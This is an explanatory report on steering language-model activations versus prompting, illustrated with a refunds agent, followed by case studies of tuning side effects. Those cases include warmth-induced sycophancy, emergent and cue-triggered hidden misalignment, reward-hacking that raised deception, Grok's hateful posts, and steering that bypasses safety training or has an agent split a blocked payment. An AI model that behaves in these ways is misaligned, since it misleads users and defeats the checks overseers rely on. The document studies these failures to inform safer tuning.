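This slider scored 0.61 on the test where numbers in the prompt scored 0.32. That is still well short of 1, and the model that did the rating agreed only moderately with human raters. Zhang and colleagues then asked 12 people to reproduce a series of target texts. On average, participants matched 3.61 of four target properties with the new controls and 3.31 with ordinary prompting, a modest gain. Some had to learn the scale by trial and error. One tried the maximum first to find the boundary, and only then could make sense of the settings in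 between.

The method suits qualities that come in degrees. For a discrete change, such as three paragraphs instead of two, the system rewrites the prompt. Zhang and colleagues caution that "funny" and "professional" depend on context, so a slider for them has no universal scale. They suggest that similar controls might one day set an agent's initiative or its use of tools, but they tested only writing. A slider that works on the tone of an email may behave quite differently on a refund decision, which depends on lookups and reasoning over several steps.

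### Adding a direction to the activations

Steering acts earlier, on the activations from which the model calculates its probabilities. At a chosen layer, the software makes one addition:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the list of activations, v is a direction associated with the behaviour, and α is the strength, which the slider sets. Suppose the retailer runs an open model with only three activations in the chosen layer. It gives the model the same set of requests twice, first with an instruction to be lenient and then with an instruction to be strict. The activations average [0.8, 0.1, 0.2] in the lenient runs and [0.2, 0.1, 1.0] in the strict ones. Subtracting the second list from the first gives v = [0.6, 0, −0.8].

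A new request produces the activations [0.5, −0.2, 0.3]. Steering changes them to [0.8, −0.2, −0.1] with α = 0.5, and to [0.2, −0.2, 0.7] with α = −0.5, which pushes towards strictness. The remaining layers then work with the altered numbers, and the software usually repeats the addition for each token the model generates.

Doubling α exactly doubles the push. It does not necessarily double the change in behaviour, because the later layers do not respond in proportion.

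#### Where the direction comes from

Subtracting averages is the most common method. Bas and Novak (2025) used it in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* to build directions for 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts that called for it and five that called for the opposite or something neutral, and paired every prompt with 20 questions.

The weights of a probe also define a direction, which software can add to the model's activations instead of just measuring them along it. A sparse autoencoder supplies a direction for each of its features. Anthropic's Golden Gate Claude used one of these features, and kept bringing up the bridge in answers to unrelated questions. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most. Some techniques limit the change to a few attention heads,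 the parts of a layer that move information between tokens.

Changing the training prompts used to build a steering direction may not make a behaviour easier to control. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared directions built from seven kinds of prompt. The directions differed but performed similarly across datasets. Each had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied widely from case to case. The study concluded that this variation comes mainly from how the model represents the behaviour, which better training examples cannot fix. Bas and Novak cite earlier research in which steering moved some behaviours the wrong way.

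The examples also determine what the slider controls. Fan and colleagues built a direction for altruism from a game in which rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing, and they labelled every accepted offer as altruistic. But a purely selfish player would also accept a low offer, since it beats getting nothing. The retailer could make a similar mistake if it built a leniency direction from past discretionary refunds and the customers who received them had been unusually insistent. The slider might then make the agent give in to pressure.

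Steering has already been sold commercially. In a November 2024 blog post, *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, Goodfire argued that features allow continuous adjustment where prompts often force a choice between two extremes. It supported this with a chart of average response length at different steering strengths. It also suggested a customer service agent that offers bigger discounts when the model detects an angry customer. In February 2026 Goodfire added a notice that it had deprecated its demonstration interface and API.

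### Sliders found in the model's own drafts

With all of these methods, someone has to decide in advance what the slider should control. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *DimSteer*, look instead for qualities that already vary when a model answers the same prompt several times. Their system works in five steps:

1. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, writes 30 drafts in response to one prompt.
2. The software records the activations in layer 21 and averages them over each draft, which gives 30 lists of numbers.
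3. Principal component analysis finds up to three directions along which the lists differ most.
4. A second model compares drafts from the two ends of each direction and gives it a label, such as "Formality" or "Urgency".
5. The user moves a slider for each label, and the software steers the next draft along that direction.

The formula, h ← h + ‖h‖αv, differs slightly from the basic one. Here ‖h‖ is the overall size of the activations and v has length one, so a given α makes the same relative change whether the activations are large or small. The sliders run from −1.5 to 1.5, and the software adds the directions together when the user moves several at once.

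In a study with 16 participants, revising a text took 3.2 minutes on average with the sliders and 5.7 minutes with written prompts. Participants found the sliders less demanding and rated their success about the same with both. Fifteen said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. But the 16 participants split nine to seven on which gave them more control, and evenly on which they would use for their own writing.

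They were also doubtful that each slider changed only what its label described, rating this a median of 4.5 out of 7. The labels may explain this, since the three sliders for a description of a night market were "Vivid", "Sensational" and "Atmosphere", which are unlikely to be independent of one another. Mallavarapu and Gu stress that a slider is specific to the prompt that produced it, and that a slider with the same label may work differently on another task.

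For the refunds agent, 30 drafts of one refusal letter would probably yield sliders for tone. If the agent refused the customer in every draft, leniency would not vary, so no leniency slider could appear. If it refused in half of them, a leniency slider might appear, but the more urgent finding for the retailer would be that this customer's outcome depends on chance.

### How far the handle can turn

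Within a narrow range, steering can work as a slider should, with the behaviour increasing as the strength is raised. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) steered a Qwen model with 3 billion weights towards acknowledging a message instead of offering feedback on it. The model did so for 65% of 60 messages without steering, 82% at a strength of 0.5 and 98% at 1.0. At 1.5, its text stopped making sense.

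*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) steered personality traits such as extraversion and found that the output turned into gibberish beyond a strength of 0.4. This limit can't be compared with the one in *They Infer What You Meant*, because only that paper measures strength relative to the typical size of the activations. A value of α therefore means little without the model, layer and formula it came from.

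Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20. As they increased the strength, the behaviour typically became more pronounced, peaked at a low to moderate setting and then faded, while coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout. Steered answers averaged 44 out of 100 for relevance and 49 for coherence. Two prompted models averaged 79 and 82 for relevance and about 88 for coherence. The averages cover all the trials, so they probably include settings that nobody would use. But if a slider went past the peak, moving it further up would make the agent less lenient, and the retailer would have to test the whole range to find the peak.

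The results also depended on the kind of behaviour. On personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and prompting the same model scored 87.9. On imitations of public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. Bas and Novak argue that steering can strengthen a disposition the model already has but struggles to supply knowledge. By that reasoning, steering might make the retailer's agent more patient but could not teach it that the cut-off is 44 days.

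There seems to be no easy way to predict which directions will work. Across the 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found almost no relationship between how well steering worked and how far apart the activations for the two sets of examples were. More examples did help, at least for the vegan persona they report in detail, by allowing stronger steering before the quality collapsed.

### A proposal for agency sliders

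The most ambitious proposal for agents builds on a dashboard for chatbots. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to infer a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from LLaMa2Chat-13B's activations. The dashboard displayed these guesses during the conversation, and users could correct them. If a user set the gender to male, for example, the software steered the model towards treating the user as male and produced a new answer.

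To test the controls, Chen and colleagues asked 30 questions for each user characteristic and steered the model towards opposite values, such as an adolescent and an older adult. GPT-4 then matched each answer to the intended user correctly in 93% to 100% of cases. Probes trained to read a characteristic detected it slightly more accurately than the directions used for this steering, but steering with those probes succeeded in only 80% to 93% of cases.

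Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose to replace the user's characteristics with three dimensions of the agent's own conduct:

- Preference rigidity is how consistently the agent sticks to its preferences across tasks. A rigid refunds agent might offer store credit whatever the customer's situation.
- Independent operation is how far the agent proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of asking. The refunds agent might assume a delivery date when the lookup fails.
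- Goal persistence is how doggedly the agent pursues its goal when something gets in the way. If the payment system held a €140 refund, a persistent agent might try two payments of €70.

Each dimension would have a slider with a target between −1 and 1. One probe would read the current level from the activations, and another would supply the direction v. A controller would then adjust α until the reading matched the target. Boddy and Joseph would define an α of 1 as the push that shifts the reading by one standard deviation on a fixed set of test cases. They say this standard unit would give a setting a stable meaning across models and deployments.

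Boddy and Joseph's proposal includes no experiments, and they acknowledge that it needs empirical validation. One reason for doubt is that a standard deviation depends on how much a particular model varies. A shift of one standard deviation might be tiny on a model that is nearly always persistent but could transform the behaviour of a more erratic one.

The controller could also reach its target without changing what the agent does. Steering alters the same activations that the probe measures, so the reading may rise simply because the software has added v. Counting the agent's actions at each slider setting, such as how often it tries another route after the system blocks a payment, would show whether its behaviour has changed.

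### Steering against prompting

The broadest test of steering so far gives little support to the idea that it can replace written instructions. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, compared prompting with several steering methods on three open models with 8 to 9 billion weights. The test covers five domains:

- following a rule about the form of an answer, such as using only lower-case letters
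- deciding whether to call a tool, ask for missing information or do nothing
- solving mathematics problems
- reasoning at less length without losing accuracy
- judging whether an agent's next action on a computer is safe

The table shows percentage success rates in the three domains most relevant to agents. Each cell gives the rate with no control, with prompting, and with the best steering method for that row and model. Choosing the best method after seeing the results makes steering look more effective than it would be in practice, because an organisation would have to pick one in advance.

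| Measure | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule about form | 3.2 / 95.6 / 39.3 | 0.5 / 90.9 / 28.0 | 0.5 / 89.9 / 34.0 |
| Makes the right first decision about a tool | 32.0 / 40.5 / 42.0 | 25.7 / 41.0 / 29.2 | 38.7 / 65.7 / 46.3 |
| Also makes the right follow-up call | 13.0 / 24.5 / 18.3 | 2.0 / 20.8 / 4.0 | 20.5 / 45.3 / 26.5 |
| Succeeds over several turns | 8.3 / 9.5 / 10.5 | 3.0 / 4.7 / 7.0 | 0.5 / 1.0 / 1.2 |
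| Judges the safety of an action correctly | 37.2 / 46.9 / 48.3 | 34.7 / 51.1 / 46.1 | 33.8 / 48.9 / 51.1 |

In the first row, prompting did far better than the best steering, at 90% to 96% against 28% to 39%, but only the prompted models could read the rule. The steered models saw just the user's question and had no guidance except a direction built from other questions. Cai and colleagues designed the test this way to find out whether steering alone could produce the behaviour. An organisation would normally keep its written instruction and add steering to it, but the comparison did not include that combination.

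Of the individual rules, steering did best on writing in lower case. When the rule was to end with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!", every steering method scored zero on every model. This fits Bas and Novak's finding that steering can change a model's manner but has trouble producing specific content.

The results on tools show that it is risky to judge a slider by an agent's first action. On Qwen, a direction found by principal component analysis led to a correct first decision in 42.0% of cases, against 40.5% for prompting. But it led to a correct follow-up in only 16.3% of cases, against 24.5% for prompting. The refunds agent, for example, might correctly ask for a missing order number but then fail to use it when the customer supplies it. On the other two models, prompting was better at both stages.

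In conversations of several turns, the best steering method beat prompting on all three models. On Qwen, though, it won by one percentage point, or six conversations out of 600, and both methods failed in about 90% of the conversations.

Steering along one direction also shortened Llama's reasoning by 23%, but the share of correct answers fell from 51% to 34%. A written request for brevity shortened the reasoning by 30% and left accuracy at 47%. Steering hardly shortened Qwen's or Gemma's reasoning.

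The mathematics results suggest that a slider's benefits may not carry over to a new task. All five directions tested on Qwen improved its accuracy by about one to three percentage points on problems from the collection used to build them, but none improved its score on a second set. On a third set, from a harder competition, the best direction raised the score from 10% to 27%, but the set has only 30 problems, so this was a rise from three correct answers to eight.

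### Where steering was smoother

Steering worked much better in Fan and colleagues' gambling experiment. "Barely risky" had done nothing and "slightly risky" had gone too far, but steering could produce the behaviour in between. When the researchers turned up two features related to risk, the agents began to gamble once the prize reached about 75 points. A somewhat stronger setting lowered that threshold to between 65 and 70.

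Steering with a probe's direction was even more precise. Fan and colleagues chose target switching points from about 30 to 200 points and searched for the steering strength that would produce each one. The agents' switching points missed the targets by about two points on average. A leniency slider that worked this well could give the retailer its 12%.

However, the researchers did this search on the gambling game itself, so the result shows only that they could calibrate a slider for one repeated choice. The same setting might not make an agent equally cautious about anything else. Steering also had less of an advantage on other tasks. In the game about sharing points, a good set of examples in the prompt was competitive with steering. When the task was to think of uses for a brick, asking the model to reason first raised its creativity score by about 1.5 points, while turning up features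 for creativity lowered it by 0.2.

The two studies disagree less than their main results suggest. Fan and colleagues tuned the degree of a single preference in a simple choice, with a slider calibrated for that choice. Cai and colleagues mostly asked for exact results or for success on a whole task. Steering seems to suit adjustments of degree, while written instructions are better for conveying requirements. The refunds agent needs both, since "be a little more patient" is a matter of degree and the returns policy is a set of requirements.

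### What else moves

A slider can change the facts in an answer even when its label concerns something else. Chen and colleagues asked their chatbot about travelling to Hawaii, and it suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it falsely said that no direct flights were available. Similarly, a refunds agent steered towards thrift might tell a customer that she is not entitled to a refund that the retailer owes her.

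One cause is overlap between directions. Fan and colleagues warn that features are not perfectly separate, so boosting one too far can activate others and change behaviour in ways that are hard to analyse. Some tendencies a direction might overlap with are easy to strengthen. In Bas and Novak's tests, the behaviours that steering increased most compared with prompting included making things up, seeking power and flattering the user. Changing a model's activations can also weaken its refusals of harmful requests. Fan and colleagues cite research in which removing a single direction reliably bypassed safety training.

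A person editing one letter can usually spot such changes. Thirteen of the 16 people in Mallavarapu and Gu's study used a view that highlighted what each slider had changed. An organisation that steers a refunds agent has to rely on samples instead.

### What small open models can and cannot tell

Almost all of this evidence comes from small models, because researchers need access to the activations and small open models need little compute to run. Such experiments can show that a mechanism exists and that a kind of failure is possible. If shortening a model's reasoning can make its answers worse, or a setting for the user's income can change a factual claim, anyone who builds a similar slider on a larger model has good reason to check for the same problem.

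Cai and colleagues' tests cannot show how often steering would impair a frontier agent. Without steering, the models succeeded in only 0.5% to 8.3% of the multi-turn tasks. That left few successes for steering to reduce, so the tests reveal little about its effect on an agent that usually succeeds.

Bas and Novak cite research which found that larger models are not necessarily easier to steer, and that it is often easier to push a model in one direction than the other. The largest model in these studies, Llama-3.3-70B, gave the smoothest control, but it did so on one of the simplest tasks, so its size may not be the reason. Running the same tests on the much larger open models that now exist would help settle this.

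A retailer that rents a closed model can't steer it, but it can put a level in the prompt. The level should preferably name the cases it covers, because "level 3: accept returns up to 14 days late" leaves less to interpretation than "leniency: 3/7". For late returns, the 44-day cut-off already in the retailer's payment code is a better control. Raising it allows more discretionary refunds, and the limit stays the same when the model changes. Each extra day adds a different number of refunds, because more customers write in on some days than on others, but the retailer can estimate that number from past requests. The agent may still refuse a request that the code would allow, so the cut-off sets a ceiling on those refunds but cannot guarantee 12%.

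## Side effects of tuning without understanding

The false claim about flights to Hawaii from Chen and colleagues' chatbot was a side effect, an unintended change in behaviour caused by a deliberate adjustment. Few companies steer activations, but many edit prompts and some train models. Prompt edits and training have both had side effects that researchers or the companies themselves later investigated. In each of five well-documented cases, the side effect appeared somewhere that ordinary checks did not cover.

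### From warmth to accuracy

Companies that make a chatbot friendlier generally assume that the content of its answers will stay the same. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested this assumption on five models, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o.

The researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. GPT-4o rewrote every reply to sound warmer, for example by adding sympathy and informal language, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts exactly the same. The researchers trained each model on the rewritten replies, then compared it with its original version on checkable questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The table shows how much higher the warm models' error rates were, averaged over models and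 subjects.

| What the user wrote | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and a statement of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a statement of admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| The question and a mistaken belief about the answer | 11 |
| The question, a mistaken belief and an emotional statement | 12.1 |

The paper's summary reports a rise in error rates of 10 to 30 percentage points, presumably for particular models and conditions, since the average rise on plain questions was lower. But even a seven-point rise is serious, because the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across the tasks.

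Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. This suggests that warmth caused the errors, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the gap in error rates from 7.4 points to 7.0.

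Asking for warmth in the system prompt had a weaker and less consistent effect, but accuracy still fell by up to 14 points on Qwen-32b and 12 on Llama-70b when users stated a mistaken belief.

Standard tests would have missed most of this. The warm models did about as well as the originals on knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on a test of broad knowledge, and they refused harmful requests about as often. The problem became much clearer when the researchers added sentences like those real users write. All five models date from 2024, and a commercial developer might train for warmth more carefully, but the test is easy to repeat on any model.

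Suppose a customer tells the refunds agent, "My father died last month and I forgot about these shoes. I think I have 60 days to return them." The retailer's return window is 30 days. On this evidence, a warmer agent is more likely to agree that she has 60. The retailer could check for this by sending the same request with and without the bereavement, and with and without the mistaken belief.

### From one personality to all the others

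From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to training for "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality that accounted for only 2.5% of responses.

The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and the software adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. One reward was meant to encourage Nerdy's playful style, but it also tended to favour answers that mentioned creatures. OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present and evidently expected the effect to stay there. But every personality runs on the same weights, and OpenAI describes a loop that could spread the habit:

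1. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins.
2. The model mentions goblins more often in the answers it writes during training.
3. Some of those answers become examples for further fine-tuning.
4. The fine-tuned model mentions goblins more readily still.

OpenAI had a chance to catch this early. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked to include the word in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, but both words were still so rare that nobody was alarmed.

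After GPT-5.4 used creature words even more, OpenAI sorted the mentions by personality. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, a rate per response nearly 80 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared training answers to the same tasks with and without creature words, and found that the Nerdy reward scored the answers with them higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI also found that use of the words grew during training by nearly the same proportion with or without the Nerdy prompt.

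That last measurement would have exposed the spread if taken during the original training, but someone would have had to suspect goblins first. Without that suspicion, software could still have compared how often the old and new models used each word and listed the largest changes.

In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its programming agent, Codex, to suppress the mentions.

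The goblins were mostly harmless, but a reward could spread a less visible habit in the same way, such as giving in whenever a customer insists. A retailer that rents the model might notice the habit in the model's traces, but could not inspect the laboratory's rewards to find the source.

### From a narrow task to general conduct

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. This spread of bad behavior from a narrow task to unrelated ones is called emergent misalignment.

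The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the well-known rate of about 20% came from eight questions the original researchers had picked for their interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. The effect can also be stronger in newer models, reaching about 50% on GPT-4.1 according to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026).

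Few companies would deliberately train a model on insecure code, but bad examples can get into training data by accident. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, found the same effect after training GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law or car maintenance. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm than obviously wrong ones. A retailer's old refusal letters could easily contain subtly wrong answers, for instance if clerks had told customers that the shop was not responsible for a faulty kettle after 30 days.

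#### The search for a cause

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after the training. One feature had an especially strong effect on the misalignment. In ordinary text, it responded mostly to the speech of morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering the original model towards it produced malicious answers, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed such answers.

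Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text. A malicious character would plausibly give bad advice, so strengthening that character is one way to fit the bad examples, but it also strengthens the character's other habits.

This is plausible, and the steering results support it, but the cause is still in dispute. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the rival explanations rest on different models, data and training methods, so they cannot be tested against each other. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations before the training to partly predict its behavior afterward, so the starting model seems to matter as well as the examples.

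*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of the effect. Its results also cast doubt on how easy the damage is to repair. Misaligned models in its experiments seemed to recover after very few good examples, but this apparent recovery was largely due to a difference in length between the good and bad examples. Wang and colleagues had reported a similarly quick recovery, in which 120 examples of secure code cut GPT-4o's misalignment to 0.1%.

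#### Attempts at prevention

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that the problem comes from training for too long. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o showed the problem. Only two of the open models, both with more than 200 billion weights, showed it in both training runs. Three others showed it in one run.

In the affected runs, the models learned most of the task before their general conduct got measurably worse. Stopping training at the last version that still passed the conduct test kept 93% of the task performance on average. This remedy is practical and doesn't require access to activations. However, when Schreiber and Goldstein tried adversarial prompts, the early version of Qwen3-235B, one of the two affected models, behaved much like the fully trained version.

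Other methods change the training. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every bad training example, then leave it out when the model is deployed. The model tends to associate the bad behaviour with the instruction. Schreiber and Goldstein report that this reduced misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) calls it the leading defence, but cites evidence that restoring or paraphrasing the instruction brings the misalignment back.

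*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried a related method at an earlier stage of training. It reduced misalignment outside the training subject from 41% to a still high 17%. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reduced misalignment by up to 95% by discouraging the model from strengthening a small set of features. The misalignment returned with prolonged training, apparently through other features or layers.

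#### Misalignment that depends on a cue

The most worrying result is that models can seem cured of misalignment but still misbehave in some contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no malicious answers when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were malicious when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

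They found the same pattern with several remedies, including diluting the bad data with good examples and training on good examples afterwards.

| Training | Cue added to the test | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on a mix of 90% insecure code and 10% good chat | A request to format the answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 examples of good chat | The same | Near zero | 0.41% |
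| GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users requested for teaching | A note that the answer is for a class | Near zero | 7.1% |

The second row shows that further training removed most of the problem. The third corrects the original research, which had found no broad misalignment when users asked for the insecure code for a legitimate purpose.

Inoculated models could respond to cues that seemed innocent. After training on insecure code with the "evil assistant" instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers when its system prompt was "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", while the ordinary GPT-4.1 did not. In another experiment, a model trained with an instruction to adopt unexpected characters sometimes did so even when the test prompt told it never to.

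A developer who tested these models with the usual questions would have concluded that the models were safe. Questions that resembled the bad training data would have revealed that the models were unsafe, but only someone who knew what was in that data could have written those questions.

### From a few instructions to public conduct

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies publicly to posts on X when users mention it. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces much of xAI's explanation. Late on 7 July, an update to the code that supplies Grok's input added a set of old instructions, which stayed there for 16 hours until xAI switched the bot off.

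xAI looked for the cause by ablation and blamed three lines. The first told Grok to "tell it like it is" without fear of offending "people who are politically correct". The second told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to go along with hateful threads when it should have refused.

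By this account, the engineers believed that they were updating code and did not intend to change Grok's instructions. According to *Groks instructies*, an unofficial copy of the full statement, xAI normally tested each new model alone before a release, then tested the complete bot against the kinds of people who use X. The statement does not explain whether the July update went through these tests. Comparing the complete text sent to the model before and after the update would have revealed the extra lines, even to someone who did not know what they would do. Replaying hostile threads, as xAI did afterwards, would probably have shown their effect.

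xAI had reason to be careful. In May 2025, it had blamed an unauthorised employee when Grok brought up "white genocide" in conversations. According to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, it responded by adding checks to its code review and promising constant monitoring. Neither prevented the July incident.

The three old lines in the prompt may not fully explain Grok's behaviour. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI deliberately changed Grok's published prompt over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes another new instruction that told Grok to assume media viewpoints are biased. The evidence that the old lines alone caused the behaviour comes from xAI's own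 experiments, which outsiders cannot repeat on the same system.

Dubiński and colleagues tried two of those lines on GPT-4.1 and found no misalignment in the ordinary model. But they tested it with general questions, not threads full of extremist posts, so the result doesn't contradict xAI. It suggests that whether an instruction is harmful can depend on the model and its inputs.

The incident also caused a later problem. When users asked the new Grok 4 for its surname, it gave bad answers. xAI's explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, was that Grok had no surname, so it searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI adjusted the prompt again. It had already changed Grok's instructions on 11 July, and on 15 July it restored an earlier version that allowed politically incorrect answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says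 xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

### From users' approval to flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o in ChatGPT too eager to please. The model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. This tendency to affirm whatever a user believes or wants is called sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The ratings seemed a reasonable signal because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

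Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. The new version did well. But the test largely measured whether users liked the answers, the same thing the new reward had encouraged, so it was unlikely to show that the model had been tuned too far toward pleasing them.

Expert testers had told OpenAI that something felt off, but they were concerned about the model's tone and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI weighed this warning against the good test results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process did not include a test for it. Ibrahim and colleagues later used a method that would probably have exposed the problem. They added a mistaken belief to a question and checked whether the model agreed.

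OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night, two days after the rollout, to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so many people had used the update by then. The company has since promised to block releases over behaviour or personality problems, even when A/B test results look good.

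A refunds agent that learned from customers' ratings would probably become more generous, because people who get their money back give better ratings.

### Does safe tuning need understanding?

By their own accounts, neither company had to look inside a model to fix these problems. xAI found its three lines by removing text and rerunning the system. OpenAI traced the goblins by counting words and comparing reward scores, and it ended the flattery by restoring the old version. Willison (2025) compares OpenAI's review of the GPT-4o update to a good report on a service outage. Software engineers often handle outages in this way, by restoring the last working version, finding the change responsible and adding a test for the fault. On this view, people who tune agents mostly need better tests. Schreiber and Goldstein's early stopping fits this view, since it relies on measured behaviour rather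 than a theory of why training goes wrong.

But in most engineering, a test also gives evidence about untested cases. A bridge that holds a 40-tonne lorry will hold a car. A test about a road trip gives no such evidence about a fishing trip, and a tester who had never heard of the poisonous recipes would have had no reason to ask about fishing. The warm models and the flattering GPT-4o had also passed the tests their developers would normally have run. This is the best argument for the other side's view that tests cover only the side effects someone thought of.

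Open-ended use can reveal side effects that nobody thought to test for, as can software that identifies the largest differences between two versions of a model. OpenAI's testers sensed a problem with GPT-4o although they were not looking for sycophancy, and its employees immediately noticed GPT-5.5's references to goblins.

However, these methods work best when a side effect is frequent or striking. If 0.41% of a model's answers were malicious, as in the second row of the table on cues, someone who read 100 answers would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no malicious ones. At the same rate, an agent handling 10,000 requests a month would give about 41 malicious answers. Some of them might not look malicious. For example, a customer may believe a polite letter that wrongly says her kettle is out of guarantee.

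Looking inside the model could give early warning in such cases. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though their test still showed no misalignment. It also became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on other tests.

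Still, this method also depends partly on knowing what to look for. Wang and colleagues knew which feature to watch because they had already studied misaligned models. The feature was among the 100 that changed most on the training examples alone, but someone would still have had to recognise its importance. Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively straightforward because the misbehaviour was known, easy to reproduce and the result of a short period of training. Given these limits and the doubts that *An Emergent Mirage* raises about stable internal signs, normal-looking activations are not enough to justify trusting a model.

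Knowing what had gone into the change helped more in these cases. Once OpenAI had found the reward that favoured goblins, it searched its training data for similar words and found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Dubiński and colleagues could find the hidden misalignment because they had chosen the bad examples themselves. People can gain this kind of understanding without access to activations, and they can use it to decide what to test.

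An organisation can therefore tune a model safely without knowing how it works inside, provided it can limit the damage and undo the change. The retailer's new instruction on late returns meets both conditions, because the payment code caps each refund and anyone with access can delete the instruction. Good tests are probably enough for the retailer, although the Grok case shows that taking 16 hours to undo a change can be too long when the output is public.

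Training deserves more caution because its effects are harder to remove. The goblins remained after the personality they came from was gone, and 10,000 good examples did not quite eliminate the effects of insecure code. If the retailer wanted to fine-tune an agent on its clerks' old letters, it should first read a sample from each department. If the electronics team had often misled customers about faulty goods, the retailer should remove those letters, then test the trained agent on kettles as well as coats in case it missed any of them.

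## Testing a change and releasing it

The retailer now has three edits to release: the new instruction on late returns, the cut-off in the payment code, and the deletion of the old sentence about long-standing customers. A careful release takes seven steps.

| Step | What the retailer does | What this can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze | Saves the current version with all its settings | Later changes that nobody announced | Parts that the vendor doesn't show |
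| 2. Evaluate | Runs target, guard and general evaluations on the old and new versions | An edit that does nothing, or does damage someone expected | Requests unlike those in the tests |
| 3. Ablate | Removes the new instruction, then reverses the other edits one at a time | Which edit caused a difference | Effects outside the evaluations used |
| 4. Replay | Runs last month's requests through both versions with a dummy payment tool | Odd requests that nobody would have invented | Customers' reactions to the new replies |
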